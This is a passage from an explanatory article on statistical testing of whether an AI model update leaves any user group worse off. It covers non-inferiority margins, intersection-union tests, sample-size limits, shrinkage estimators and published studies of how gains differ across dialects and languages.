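| Under 50, low | +16.3 | 7.9 | 4.28 |
| 50 and over, low | −11.4 | 6.9 | 2.74 |
| Under 50, high | −4.7 | 6.1 | 0.59 |
| 50 and over, high | −15.1 | 5.5 | 7.62 |

Q⁺ is 4.28 and Q⁻ is 10.94, so Q is 4.28 and the p-value is 0.088. At the 5% level, the test does not establish that the treatments' effects had opposite signs.

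For an update, though, this is the wrong null hypothesis. If a new model made every group worse, no two groups would have effects of opposite signs, and the Gail-Simon test would correctly fail to reject it. The SAS manual *The FREQ Procedure* describes a one-sided version whose null hypothesis is that no group got worse. It replaces Q with Q⁻ and K−1 with K. On the breast cancer data, its p-value is about 0.007, so a hospital replacing one treatment with the other would have strong evidence that the change harmed some group, even though the standard Gail-Simon test was not significant.

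Newer methods can draw stronger conclusions from the same data. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) tests separately whether all effects could be positive and whether all could be negative, and finds a qualitative interaction only if it can reject both. Heller and Solari applied a test of this kind to the four groups and got a p-value of 0.040. Their own method puts limits on how many groups gained or lost. With 95% confidence, it finds that at least one group lost and identifies patients aged 50 and over with high receptor levels as a group that lost. With 20 groups of users, a developer could similarly report that at least three had lost, even if it could name only one of them.

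### Showing that no group lost

No amount of data can show that a group's gain is exactly zero, because a small enough loss would produce nearly identical results. *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (Hudson and Shojaie, 2020) reports this problem in the standard test, which can never confirm that an effect is present in one group and absent in another, however large the sample.

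This is why a non-inferiority test needs a margin. Its null hypothesis is that the group lost δ or more. The developer calculates a one-sided 95% lower limit for the group gain,

estimated gain − 1.645 × standard error,

and the group passes if this limit is above −δ. Here uncertainty counts against the update, so a developer who asks too few questions will usually fail to get approval.

Adding 1.645 standard errors instead gives an upper limit, which can show whether there was a loss at all. The table lists four possible results, assuming a 1-point margin and that the models disagree on 10% of questions.

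| Questions | Estimated gain (points) | Lower to upper limit (points) | Proof of a loss? | Proof that any loss is below 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,500 | +0.2 | −0.2 to +0.6 | No | Yes |
| 15,500 | −0.5 | −0.9 to −0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| 15,500 | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.4 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | −0.5 | −2.1 to +1.1 | No | No |

Many small groups will have results like the last row. If a developer reports only whether losses were significant, the first and last rows will look the same, although the evidence for them is very different.

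The developer can test the claim for all groups with an intersection-union test, which approves the update only if every group passes its own non-inferiority test. *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (Berger, 1980) develops the theory for buyers checking the quality of goods. Upholstery fabric, for example, has to meet separate standards for strength, shrinkage, colourfastness and flammability. The buyer tests each property at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test.

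Requiring every group to pass its own test at the 5% level needs no correction for the number of tests. Suppose some group has really lost δ or more, so the developer should not approve the update. The developer will approve it only if that group passes its test, so the chance of a mistaken approval is at most 5%. Testing other groups can't raise that chance, because they have to pass too. The proof doesn't assume that the groups are independent, so they can overlap. Each group can also have its own margin.

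The chance of a false approval comes close to 5% only in the worst case, when one group has lost exactly δ and all the others are certain to pass. If two independent groups had each lost exactly δ, both would have to pass by luck, and the chance would be at most 0.25%.

The developer can skip the correction only when claiming that every group on the list passes. If 17 of the 20 groups pass, the developer can't publish those 17 as safe without one, because each of the 20 tests was a separate chance to certify a group wrongly. Certifying groups individually requires a correction such as Holm's, or lower limits that hold for all groups at once. Cherian and Candès calculate such limits by repeatedly resampling the test data and recording, each time, the largest error in any group's estimate after adjusting for group size. Their formula works for almost any average, so a developer could use it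 for the difference between two models on each question.

### The price in power

An update has to pass the test for every group, so adding groups makes a harmless update more likely to be rejected. If a harmless update has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, its chance of passing all of them is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the music service Spotify deals with this problem in its A/B tests. The company picks "guardrail" measures that a change must not worsen by more than a margin. With ten independent guardrails at 80% power each, the chance of passing all ten is below 11%. The paper recommends dividing the acceptable risk of wrongly blocking a change by the number of guardrails. If each of 20 groups is treated as a guardrail and the acceptable risk is 20%,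 each group's share is 1%, so each test needs 99% power. This works even if the groups' results are related. If they are independent, 98.9% power is enough, since 0.989²⁰ is about 80%.

Some statisticians have tried to make the test more powerful. Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, constructed a test with the same maximum false approval rate as the standard one but a better chance of approval whenever approval is correct. *Testing for similarity of dose response in multi-regional clinical trials* (2024) offers a more powerful test of whether several patient groups respond to a drug as the whole trial population does.

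But Berger cites an earlier result by the statistician Erich Lehmann that, under certain conditions, any test more powerful than the intersection-union test breaks the rule that better results must never turn an approval into a rejection. The simpler intersection-union test is easier to defend, because a developer who used a test that broke this rule might have to explain why it blocked one update but approved another, even though every group did at least as well under the blocked one.

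### A worked example with 20 groups

Suppose the new model gets 5% of a group's questions newly right and 5% newly wrong, so the true group gain is zero. As before, *D* is +1 for a newly right answer, −1 for a newly wrong one and 0 otherwise. The variance of *D* is

0.05 + 0.05 − (0.05 − 0.05)² = 0.10.

With *n* questions, the standard error of the group gain is √(0.10/*n*). With a 1-point margin, the number of questions needed is

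*n* = 0.10 × (z₁ + z₂)² / 0.01² = 1,000 × (z₁ + z₂)²,

where z₁ is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ depends on the power.

- For 80% power in one group, z₂ is 0.842. This gives 1,000 × 2.487² ≈ 6,200 questions.
- For an 80% chance that all 20 groups pass, each needs 98.9% power and z₂ is 2.287. This gives 1,000 × 3.932² ≈ 15,500 questions per group, or about 310,000 altogether.

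Suppose the developer asks 15,500 questions in one group and finds that 790 answers are newly right and 810 are newly wrong. The estimated gain is −20/15,500, or −0.13 points, with a standard error of 0.26. The lower limit is −0.13 − 1.645 × 0.26 = −0.55 points, which is above −1, so the group passes. With this many questions, a group passes if its measured loss is below about 0.58 points, but with 6,200 questions the loss must be below about 0.34 points.

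These figures assume that each group's questions are an independent random sample of what the group would ask, that the grading is correct and that the groups don't overlap. They also assume that all groups have the same disagreement rate and a true gain of exactly zero. The number of questions needed depends heavily on the true gain. If every group gained 1 point, the distance from the margin would double and the developer would need only a quarter as many questions, about 3,900 per group. If every group lost half a point, which the margin allows, the developer would need four times as many, about 62,000 per group. An update that clearly helps everyone therefore needs far fewer questions to get approved than one that merely does no harm.

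The 10% disagreement rate is realistic for a compressed model. Kübler and colleagues found rates of about 3% to 13% for most of the quantized models they tested. Even running the same model again, or on different hardware or software, changed 1.3% to 2.8% of the results. A newly trained model may differ more from the old one. In the comparison of Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 described earlier, the results changed on 329 of 2,000 questions (16%) in a single run. At a rate of 20%, the developer would need twice as many questions as at 10%.

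Only questions on which the two models disagree help a test for losses, so Kübler and colleagues suggest leaving out those on which the models are unlikely to differ. They ran one model ten times with some randomness on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 on which its result never changed. Removing those would have cut the test almost in half while keeping 86% to 89% of the disagreements between the original model and two compressed versions of it. This is riskier with a newly trained model, which may fail on questions that the old model always got right. The developer would also have to rescale the margin, because a 1-point loss on all questions is a larger loss on the ones that remain.

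### Who should set the margin

The size of the test depends heavily on the margin. With a 10% disagreement rate and no true change, 80% power requires:

| Margin (points) | Questions if there is only one group | Questions per group if 20 groups must pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24,700 | 61,800 |
| 1 | 6,200 | 15,500 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 3,900 |
| 5 | 250 | 620 |

A team that wants to release a model quickly can therefore save a lot of money by choosing a generous margin. Suppose a group's accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, so that it gets 14 wrong answers per hundred instead of 10, a 40% increase. With plenty of data, this group would almost certainly pass under a 5-point margin. The team could truthfully report that every group had met the non-inferiority standard, and few readers would realise that it allowed such a loss.

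The margin should reflect how much the loss matters to the group, not how many test questions the developer can afford. *Testing for subgroup treatment effect consistency in the Cox model* (2026) takes this approach in medicine, where the aim is to show that any differences between patient groups are clinically negligible. For a chatbot, the margin is easier to judge when converted into wrong answers. Someone who asks 20 questions a week would get about ten more wrong answers a year if accuracy fell by one percentage point. That might be acceptable for film recommendations but not for questions about medicines.

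The people who want to release the model should not set the margin. A separate team could reasonably set it after consulting people from the groups concerned, and publish it with the reasons. Schultzberg and colleagues say that a company can require every experiment to protect certain important measures. The company could also set the margins for those measures centrally. If the developer can't afford a test with the margin that users would accept, it should report that the test was inconclusive rather than widen the margin.

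The margin must also apply to the lower limit rather than to the raw score. When Kübler and colleagues ran an unchanged model on different hardware, its score on one benchmark changed by 0.53 points. A rule that applied a half-point margin to raw scores could therefore reject a model that hadn't changed.

### What the meval toolbox tests

*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) is a free toolbox that automates subgroup testing, designed mainly for medical imaging. The user provides a model's predictions, the correct answers, information about the patients, a minimum group size and a limit on how many attributes to combine. The toolbox then tests the groups in three steps.

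1. It compares each group with a complementary group that differs on every attribute used to define it. For women under 25, this is men aged 25 and over. Young men and older women are left out. This takes far fewer tests than comparing every pair of groups.
2. It runs a studentized permutation test, which shuffles people between the two groups many times and recalculates the difference in performance after each shuffle. "Studentized" means that it divides each difference by its estimated standard error. Without this step, the test could give misleading results when one group is smaller or has more variable results.
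3. It applies Holm's correction to the p-values.

One case study used the toolbox to analyse a model that reads chest X-rays. Among X-rays that showed an abnormality, the share that the model wrongly labelled "no finding" differed significantly between racial groups. But AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones across all thresholds, did not differ significantly. The gap apparently arose because a single threshold worked differently for different groups.

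These tests can provide evidence of a difference between groups, but a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the groups are equal. They also compare groups under a single model. Sutariya and Petersen note that comparing two models on the same test set requires different statistics because the results are paired.

A developer could give the toolbox the difference *D* for each question as the performance measure. Its confidence intervals would then describe each group's gain, but its significance tests would show only whether one group gained more than another. If two groups each lost 5 points, the tests would not detect the losses because both groups changed by the same amount.

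Comparing complementary groups can also hide losses completely. In the earlier example of fairness gerrymandering, Black men and white women gained 6 points while Black women and white men lost 4. Comparing Black women with their complement, white men, would show no difference, and neither would comparing Black men with white women. Comparisons by race or gender alone would also show no difference, since each of those broader groups gained 1 point. For an update, the developer should compare each group's gain with zero.

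### A decision rule to write down first

The rule Spotify uses is a good starting point. It releases a change only if at least one of the measures it hopes to improve is significantly better, every guardrail passes its non-inferiority test, no measure is significantly worse and checks on the experiment itself find no problem. For a model update, a developer could write down the following before seeing any results:

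1. **What to compare.** Name the old and new models, the measure of performance, the source of the questions and the method of grading.
2. **Which groups.** List every group, and don't add, merge or drop any after the results are in.
3. **The margin.** Give a margin for each group and measure, the reason for it and the people who chose it.
4. **The number of questions.** Estimate the disagreement rate from a small trial on separate questions. Then choose enough questions that an update with no true change for any group would have an 80% chance of passing all the non-inferiority tests.
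5. **The condition for approval.** Run both models on the same questions. Approve the update only if every group's lower limit is above −δ and the lower limit for the average gain, weighted by each group's real share of users, is above zero. If the groups cover all users without overlapping, a positive average means that at least one group gained, so together these conditions establish a Pareto improvement with a margin. Neither needs a correction for the number of groups, though the condition on the average means that an update also has to bring a real benefit.
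6. **What to do about small losses.** Test separately for losses, using Holm's correction, and publish every group that this flags. A group can pass its non-inferiority test and still have a significant loss. Spotify's rule would block the change in that case. A developer who would release it anyway should say so in advance.
7. **Whether to allow a second attempt.** If a group fails because its result is uncertain, the developer may want to try again with new questions. Two independent attempts at the 5% level would give a group that had lost exactly δ almost a 10% chance of passing. If the rule allows a second attempt, each attempt should therefore use a 2.5% level from the start.
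8. **What to announce.** Write the wording for each outcome. After a pass, it could be "no group on our list lost as much as one point on this test". If any group's result remains uncertain, it should be "we could not rule out a loss of one point or more for these groups", followed by their names.

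## How much data the claim needs, and what to do about small groups

In the worked example above, testing 20 groups against a one-point margin took 15,500 questions per group. A better test might need fewer, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every possible test and gets stricter as the number of groups grows. A developer with too few questions from a small group can collect more or borrow information from other groups, but borrowing can hide the loss the test is meant to detect.

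### A limit on every possible test

The theorem is about deciding between two possibilities. Either at least one group got worse, or the minimum group gain (the smallest gain of any group) is at least ε. With d groups and m samples from each, the worst-case error of any test is at least

1 − (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2) / √d.

Gains are fractions here, so ε = 0.01 means one percentage point. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note in their supplement that the bound stays the same for deciding whether some group lost ε or no group lost anything, which is the decision a developer with a margin faces.

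The test can make two mistakes. It can conclude that every group benefited when one did not, or it can miss a real benefit. The paper defines the error as the average of the probabilities of these mistakes, but the proof bounds their sum, which is 0% for a perfect test and 100% for a coin toss.

"Worst case" means that for any test the developer picks, there is some pair of situations in which its error is at least this large. The proof uses a particularly hard pair. In the first situation, the two models are equally good for every group. In the second, one group chosen at random has lost 2ε and the rest are unaffected. The models disagree on every question in both situations, which makes the results as noisy as possible. Two similar models are easier to compare because they disagree on fewer questions.

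The table applies the formula with ε = 0.01.

| Samples in total | Yes-or-no attributes | Groups | Samples per group | Error is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3 | 8 | 6,250 | 0% |
| 50,000 | 4 | 16 | 3,125 | 53% |
| 8 billion | 18 | 262,144 | 30,517 | 13% |
| 8 billion | 19 | 524,288 | 15,258 | 97% |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that medical datasets usually have at most 50,000 samples. At that size, the bound stays below one half only with three or fewer yes-or-no attributes. Even with a sample from every person on Earth, the limit would be 18 attributes.

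A single extra attribute causes the jump from 13% to 97% because m, the number of samples per group, is in an exponent. Adding the nineteenth attribute halves m, which replaces (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2) with its square root and reduces it from about 447 to 21, while √d rises from 512 to 724.

### How many samples each group needs

The bound falls to one half when (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2) = √d/2. Taking logarithms gives the condition

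m ≥ ln(d/4) / ln(1 + 4ε²).

For small ε the denominator is close to 4ε², so halving ε quadruples the number of samples each group needs. That number grows only logarithmically with the number of groups.

| Groups | Samples per group, ε = 0.01 | Samples per group, ε = 0.05 | Samples per group, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,733 | 70 | 18 |
| 16 | 3,466 | 140 | 36 |
| 1,024 | 13,866 | 558 | 142 |
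| 1,048,576 | 31,198 | 1,254 | 319 |

When the number of groups rises from 16 to about a million, each group needs only nine times as many samples. The total still grows faster than the number of groups, because every group needs its own samples and the number needed per group also rises.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb, that each group should have more samples than there are groups, but it doesn't hold in general. With 16 groups and ε = 0.01, 17 samples per group satisfy the rule, but the formula requires 3,466. With 1,024 groups and ε = 0.1, the rule requires more than 1,024 samples per group, but the formula requires only 142. Their own example with 18 attributes fails the rule, because the groups far outnumber the samples in each. In one sentence they also state the rule backwards, saying that testing fails when samples outnumber groups.

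Meeting the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the bound is only a minimum and a real test may need much more data. With four or fewer groups, the condition is met even with no data.

A similar limit applies to estimating the minimum group gain. In the worst case, the mean squared error of any estimate is at least ln(d/4)/(16m), where d is the number of groups and m is the number of samples per group. A developer with 20 groups therefore needs at least 1,000 samples per group to bring the typical error down to one point. For 8 billion samples and a typical error of five points, the paper gives a limit of 25 attributes, but its formula gives 24.

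### Tighter limits, unequal groups and hospital data

Cornelis and colleagues tightened this theorem and extended it. Their hard case puts one group ε away from the others instead of 2ε, which replaces 4ε² with ε². To keep the average of the two error rates at or below *v*, each of d equal groups needs at least

m = ln(1 + 4d(1 − 2*v*)²) / ln(1 + ε²)

samples. Setting *v* to 25% is the same standard as a sum of one half. By this formula, 50,000 samples at ε = 0.01 support one yes-or-no attribute rather than three, and 8 billion support 16 rather than 18.

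These figures still assume that the models disagree on every question. If they disagree on a share *q* of questions, ε²/*q* replaces ε² in the calculation. With the 10% disagreement and the error rates of 5% and 20% from the 20-group example, *v* is 12.5%, and even the best possible test needs at least about 3,800 questions per group, about a quarter of the 15,500.

The extended theorem also covers groups of different sizes, but a low bound can then mislead. The bound depends on the average of (1 + ε²)^m over the groups, and one huge group can dominate that average. With 19 groups of 100 samples each and one group of a million, the bound vanishes at ε = 0.01 because the large group is so easy to check, but 100 samples are too few to tell whether any of the other 19 groups has lost a point. A developer should therefore also calculate the limit for the smallest group alone.

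For a continuous measure such as waiting time, the number of samples needed depends on how much the difference between the models varies. If that difference follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, each group needs at least (σ²/ε²) × ln(1 + 4d(1 − 2v)²) samples. With a standard deviation of five seconds, a margin of half a second, and the same 20 groups and error rates, that is about 380.

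In the intensive care comparison described earlier, Cornelis and colleagues tested for a gain of at least 0.002 in every group. Any such test would have an average error above 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the models predicted the exact length of the stay instead, the largest apparent gain was in one measure of explanation quality, which improved by 0.191 in the group that gained least. No test could confirm this gain because the measure varied too much between patients. Prediction improved by only 0.0021 in the group that gained least, but the lower bound on a test's average error was below 5%.

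They counted the prediction gain as confirmed because the estimate, 0.0021, exceeds the threshold of 0.002. That isn't enough to confirm it, because the comparison ignores sampling error and a low bound removes only one obstacle to testing.

### Borrowing strength from other groups

The theorem makes no assumptions about how groups resemble one another. A developer willing to make some can learn more from the same data, and may have little alternative when groups are very small. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses an evaluation set of 5,000 diabetes patients. The set contains 2,689 women, including 620 over 80, but only six of those 620 are Hispanic. Eight of the 32 combinations of race, age and gender have fewer than ten patients. Evaluators often leave such groups out or merge them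 into "other".

Shrinkage keeps them in by pulling each noisy estimate towards what the other groups suggest. In its simplest form,

estimate = *w* × (the group's own measured gain) + (1 − *w*) × (the average gain),

where *w* = τ²/(τ² + s²). Here s is the standard error of the group's measured gain, and τ is the standard deviation of the true gains across groups, which the developer estimates from all the data.

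Suppose the average gain is 2.45 points, τ is 2.4 points and a group has a measured loss of 8 points. If the group answered 100 questions with 12% disagreement, as group B did in the paired comparison, its standard error is 3.4 points and *w* is 0.34, so the estimate becomes a loss of 1.1 points. With 10,000 questions, *w* would be 0.98 and the estimated loss 7.8 points. This adjustment makes the estimates more accurate on average when most large losses measured in small groups are due to chance.

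A standard error estimated from a small group's own data can also be misleading. If two models disagree on 10% of questions, a group with 20 questions has a 12% chance of showing no disagreement, which would give a standard error of zero. Herlihy and colleagues instead estimate one variance from all groups and divide it by each group's size.

Their structured regression predicts each group's score from its attributes, such as being over 80 or being Hispanic, and from facts such as how often its members had been in hospital. It also has a separate term for every full combination of attributes. A penalty on the size of the terms controls the shrinkage. With no penalty, each group keeps its measured score, and with a very large one, all groups get the same score. The developer chooses the penalty by checking predictions on held-out data. On the diabetes data, the regression was much more accurate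 than separate averages, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true values about as often as they should.

Herlihy and colleagues also analysed speech recognition data with 4,282 recordings from only 105 people. When they treated every recording as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender combined to affect errors in a way that neither explained alone. That evidence disappeared when they averaged each person's recordings first. The same problem applies to the sample sizes above, because a developer learns much less about a group from a thousand questions asked by 20 users than from a thousand questions asked by a thousand users.

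*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) models each group's score as the sum of an overall effect, effects of single attributes and effects of combinations of attributes. The method estimates how large each kind of effect tends to be and shrinks its estimates accordingly. Several customers of the same model can also pool information by sharing group averages and counts but no raw data. In a test on census data from 50 US states and territories, pooling halved the error in a typical state compared with separate averages, and reduced it in all but two.

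Both papers use their methods to score a single model. For an update, the developer would apply these methods to each group's gain and its standard error, both estimated from a paired comparison. Shrinking the old and new scores separately would lose the benefit of pairing.

### Using an automatic grader's scores

An automatic grader can score every conversation cheaply, while people can check only a few. Prediction-powered inference combines the two:

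estimate = (average grader score over all conversations) + (average of human score minus grader score over the checked ones).

Suppose a grader scores both models on 5,000 of a group's conversations and the update shows a gain of 2 points. People then score a random 200 of them, and their scores put the gain 3 points lower than the grader's do on those same conversations. The corrected estimate is a loss of 1 point. Because the human checks come from the same group, this method corrects for a grader that systematically marks down a dialect. The estimate is more precise than one from the human scores alone if the grader agrees closely with people, but it can be less precise if the grader agrees poorly. A common refinement therefore multiplies the grader's scores by a factor that shrinks towards zero when they are uninformative.

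*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) adds shrinkage to this correction. The method pulls each group's corrected estimate towards a prediction based on the grader's average for that group, rather than towards a single average for all groups. Another version also uses information from related groups, such as other task types in the same benchmark.

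They tested it on two datasets where every true answer was known, sampling 10% of each dataset 100 times. The first had phi-4, a Microsoft model, answer 9,324 benchmark questions of 34 types. They used the share of earlier models that got each question right, instead of a grader, to predict whether phi-4's answer was correct. For the second, they divided PRISM, a set of 68,371 chatbot responses rated from 1 to 100 by 1,500 people, into 63 groups by model and type of conversation. Here they used a small language model as the grader, which cost about six dollars in total, and added facts such as the length of each response.

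| Method | Typical error, benchmark accuracy (points) | Typical error, PRISM ratings (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate group averages | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Shrinkage towards the overall average only | 8.0 | not reported |
| Averages corrected with predictions | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| The same, borrowing from related groups | 5.9 | 1.7 |

Most of the improvement came from the predictions, and shrinkage alone helped very little. Separate averages on twice as many benchmark questions had a typical error of 5.6 points, so smoothing reduced error almost as much as doubling the sample. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 96% of the time across both datasets. In the quarter of PRISM groups with the least precise ratings, smoothing cut the average width of the intervals from 15 points to 7.

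Borrowing information from related groups helped on the benchmark but hurt on PRISM once the extra facts were included, so the best method depends on the data. Kawano and colleagues developed a cross-validation score for choosing between methods with a single sample. Its estimate of the chosen method's error was within about 7% of the true error, while the alternatives they tried overstated it by a factor of 2.6 to 4.

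### No estimator repairs a biased sample

All of this assumes that the developer drew the graded conversations at random, or at least knows how likely each one was to be picked. Kawano and colleagues used PRISM to show what happens when that assumption is ignored. PRISM participants saw several responses and chose one to continue with. They rated the chosen responses 81.7 on average and the others 54.1. Kawano and colleagues drew samples in which rejected responses were almost twice as likely to appear, then analysed them as if they were random.

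The estimates were too low, and larger samples did not correct them. For example, if half of all responses had been chosen ones, the true average would be 67.9, but the sample average would settle at about 63.8. As the sample grew, the intervals narrowed around the wrong value and contained the true average less often.

Prediction-powered inference didn't correct this bias, because the human checks came from the same biased sample. The grader scored the responses people had chosen only about 5 points apart from the ones they hadn't, while people scored them 28 apart. Weighting would correct the bias if the developer knew the selection probabilities, but the developer can't work those out from the ratings alone. Conversations that reach human reviewers through complaints or flags have the same problem, and a random sample of a few hundred conversations may be more useful than thousands of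 these.

### How shrinkage can erase the loss

The main objection to shrinkage is that it can make a harmed group look like the unharmed majority. Khodak and colleagues acknowledge that their method is biased towards smaller disparities and could lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness. When an update raises the average, the same bias hides losses in individual groups. In Herlihy and colleagues' speech data, regression moved the estimates for the groups with the highest error rate (Black men) and the lowest (white women) towards the mean.

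The shrinkage example above shows how badly shrinkage can understate a real loss. A developer would find the same average gain of 2.45 points and τ of 2.4 if 19 groups gained exactly 3 points and group B lost 8. Shrinkage would then turn B's real loss into an estimated loss of about 1 point. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 4.9 to a gain of 2.8, which excludes the true loss of 8.

If the developer repeated the study many times, the shrunken interval for B would lie entirely below zero less than 1% of the time, while the ordinary paired test on the same 100 questions would detect the loss about 65% of the time. The shrunken intervals would still contain the truth for nearly all of the other 19 groups, giving 95% coverage overall. Good average coverage, like that reported by Kawano and colleagues, doesn't resolve this objection, because the 5% of intervals that miss the truth may all be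 for the group that was harmed.

Shrinkage can also cause an update to pass when it should fail. Suppose 19 groups gain 1 point and one loses 2. Each group has 500 questions, the models disagree on 10% of them, and the margin is 1 point. The non-inferiority test is meant to pass a group harmed this much at most 5% of the time. Using only its own data, the group that loses 2 points would pass about 1% of the time. With shrinkage, *w* is 0.18, and the group's estimate is typically a gain of 0.3 points with a lower limit of a 0.6-point loss, so it would pass about 93% of the time.

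The hard case in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' proof is also one harmed group among many unaffected ones. Shrinkage seems to avoid their limit only if we assume that such a case is unlikely.

The simplest safeguard is to use each group's own data to decide whether it passes, and to use shrunken estimates for other purposes, such as choosing which groups to study next. Grader scores can still help with this decision, because prediction-powered inference without smoothing corrects a group's estimate and doesn't pull it towards those of other groups.

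Khodak and colleagues recommend looking at confidence intervals as well as estimates. This helps, but as group B shows, an interval that relies on the same assumption about the groups as the estimate can be wrong in the same way. A developer who publishes shrunken estimates should therefore print the unshrunken ones beside them, along with *w*. For group B, readers could see from a *w* of 0.34 that two-thirds of the weight was on the average gain.

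Shrinking a group's estimate towards those of similar groups is safer than shrinking it towards the average for everyone, provided the groups are in fact similar. Khodak and colleagues found that most of their method's benefit came from the overall effect and the effects of single attributes. In the earlier invented example, a model with only those effects would predict a 1-point gain for all four combinations of race and gender, even though Black women and white men each lose 4 points.

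Herlihy and colleagues suggest goodness-of-fit tests, which check whether adding terms for combinations explains the scores significantly better. A significant result is a good reason not to rely on a simpler model. On the diabetes data, however, the tests showed no differences between groups in the share of high-risk patients the model missed, and the researchers concluded that the samples were too small to tell.

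A developer can also test the whole procedure by changing enough of the real results in one small group to create a 3-point loss, then checking whether the analysis detects it. Repeating this for each group shows in which groups the method would miss a loss of that size.

If a group has too little data for a conclusive result, the developer should sample more heavily from that group, then weight its results by its real share of users when calculating the overall average. A large company can often do this. A group that makes up 0.1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users has about 900,000 people, far more than any of these tests need. It is harder to find out who belongs to the group and to pay people to grade the answers.

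## How real updates have divided their gains

Few studies report how an update changed results for each group of users. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who compared models that anyone can download, and much of it groups results by language, dialect or type of question rather than by user. Uneven gains are common in these studies, while outright losses for a group are rarer.

### Larger models

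Developers often improve a model by making it larger and training it on more text. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps writers of different kinds of English equally. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three collections of text, using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations per model. They measured how well each model predicted the written part of the International Corpus of English, which samples educated speakers in each country it covers.

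A model's prediction error usually falls as a power of the computation used to train it. For group *g*,

E_g(F) = α_g F^(−β_g),

where F is the amount of computation, α_g sets the starting level of error and β_g sets how quickly the error falls. Dividing by the error for US English gives

E_g(F) / E_US(F) = (α_g / α_US) F^(β_US − β_g).

Group *g* falls further behind US English whenever β_g is smaller than β_US. But its own error rises only if β_g is negative, which was not the case for any variety of English in the study.

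With each tenfold increase in computation, error on Canadian English fell by 0.3% to 0.5% relative to error on US English, depending on the training text. Error on Singaporean English fell at the same rate as error on US English. Relative to US English, error rose by 0.3% to 0.8% on Nigerian English and by 0.5% to 0.9% on Sri Lankan English. These differences are small compared with the overall improvement. If error on US English fell by 15% with each tenfold increase, a relative rise of 0.8% would still leave error on Nigerian English falling by 14.3%.

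The ranking of the varieties also changed as the models grew. On one collection of text, Canadian and Sri Lankan English swapped order at about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. A developer who uses a small trial model to find the worst-served group may therefore pick the wrong one for the full-sized model.

Held and colleagues found that, across ten varieties of English, the rate of improvement had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 with the number of English speakers online in each variety's country when the corpus was collected. This may be because countries with more people online supplied more of the training text, but ten countries are too few to rule out other explanations, such as wealth or similarity to American spelling and usage. When the researchers trained a model of the same size on more text, all the varieties improved in parallel and their order did not change, but enlarging the model while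 keeping the text fixed shifted their relative positions.

Increasing model size doesn't always help most in the academic subjects where models already do best. On one collection of text, the smallest models' error was 29% higher on humanities questions than on science and mathematics questions, but the gap shrank to within 5% in the largest.

All of these models are tiny by commercial standards, and Held and colleagues acknowledge that the link between prediction error on a dialect and usefulness to its speakers is not well studied. The results support the claim that prediction did not get worse for any variety of English over this range of sizes, but they don't establish the same for the quality of answers.

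### Turning a model into a chatbot

A newly trained language model only continues text. To make it a chatbot, developers train it further on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on judgements about which of two answers is better (preference tuning). *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) measured how these steps affected different groups, using nine models built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

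One test used transcripts of a game in which a player describes a secret word without using certain related words. The model had to guess the word from conversations between American, Indian or Nigerian players. Before further training, Mistral guessed about 8% correctly for every group. Two versions with supervised fine-tuning improved by these amounts:

| Version of Mistral | American players (points) | Nigerian players (points) | Indian players (points) |
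|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

Each group's score at least doubled, so the change was a strict Pareto improvement on this test. Americans gained nearly twice as much as Indians, and the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1, which the paper presents as a harm.

Some language groups have lost performance. Ryan and colleagues tested four chatbots in nine languages on finding the answer to a question in a short passage. All four did worse in Bengali than the models they were built from, by 12.7% for Llama 2 Chat, 9.7% for Zephyr, 8.2% for Tülu and 0.8% for Starling. Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine languages.

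A likely reason is the training data. Zephyr's examples were 99.9% English, with none in Bengali. Tülu's developers also meant to train on English, but about 13% of their examples were in other languages, mostly from conversations people had shared online. Tülu improved in six of the nine languages. Only 71 of its roughly 1.3 million examples were in Bengali. Ryan and colleagues compared finished models rather than varying the data themselves, so they can't be sure that the languages in the data caused the difference.

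A second test, of multiple-choice reading comprehension, showed no significant loss in any of the nine languages, including Bengali. A developer who ran only that test could have announced that no language group was worse off.

Ryan and colleagues also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with the answers people gave in seven countries. Before Llama 2 was turned into a chatbot, it agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans. Afterwards, it agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. These figures are differences between two countries, so they don't show whether the model moved away from Nigerian opinion or just moved further towards American opinion.

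The comparison is also limited as evidence about updates because hardly anyone used the original models as chatbots, so the Bengali speakers in this study did not lose a product they had. But a developer who retrains an existing chatbot on mostly English examples could cause the same kind of loss.

### Dialect gaps in newer models

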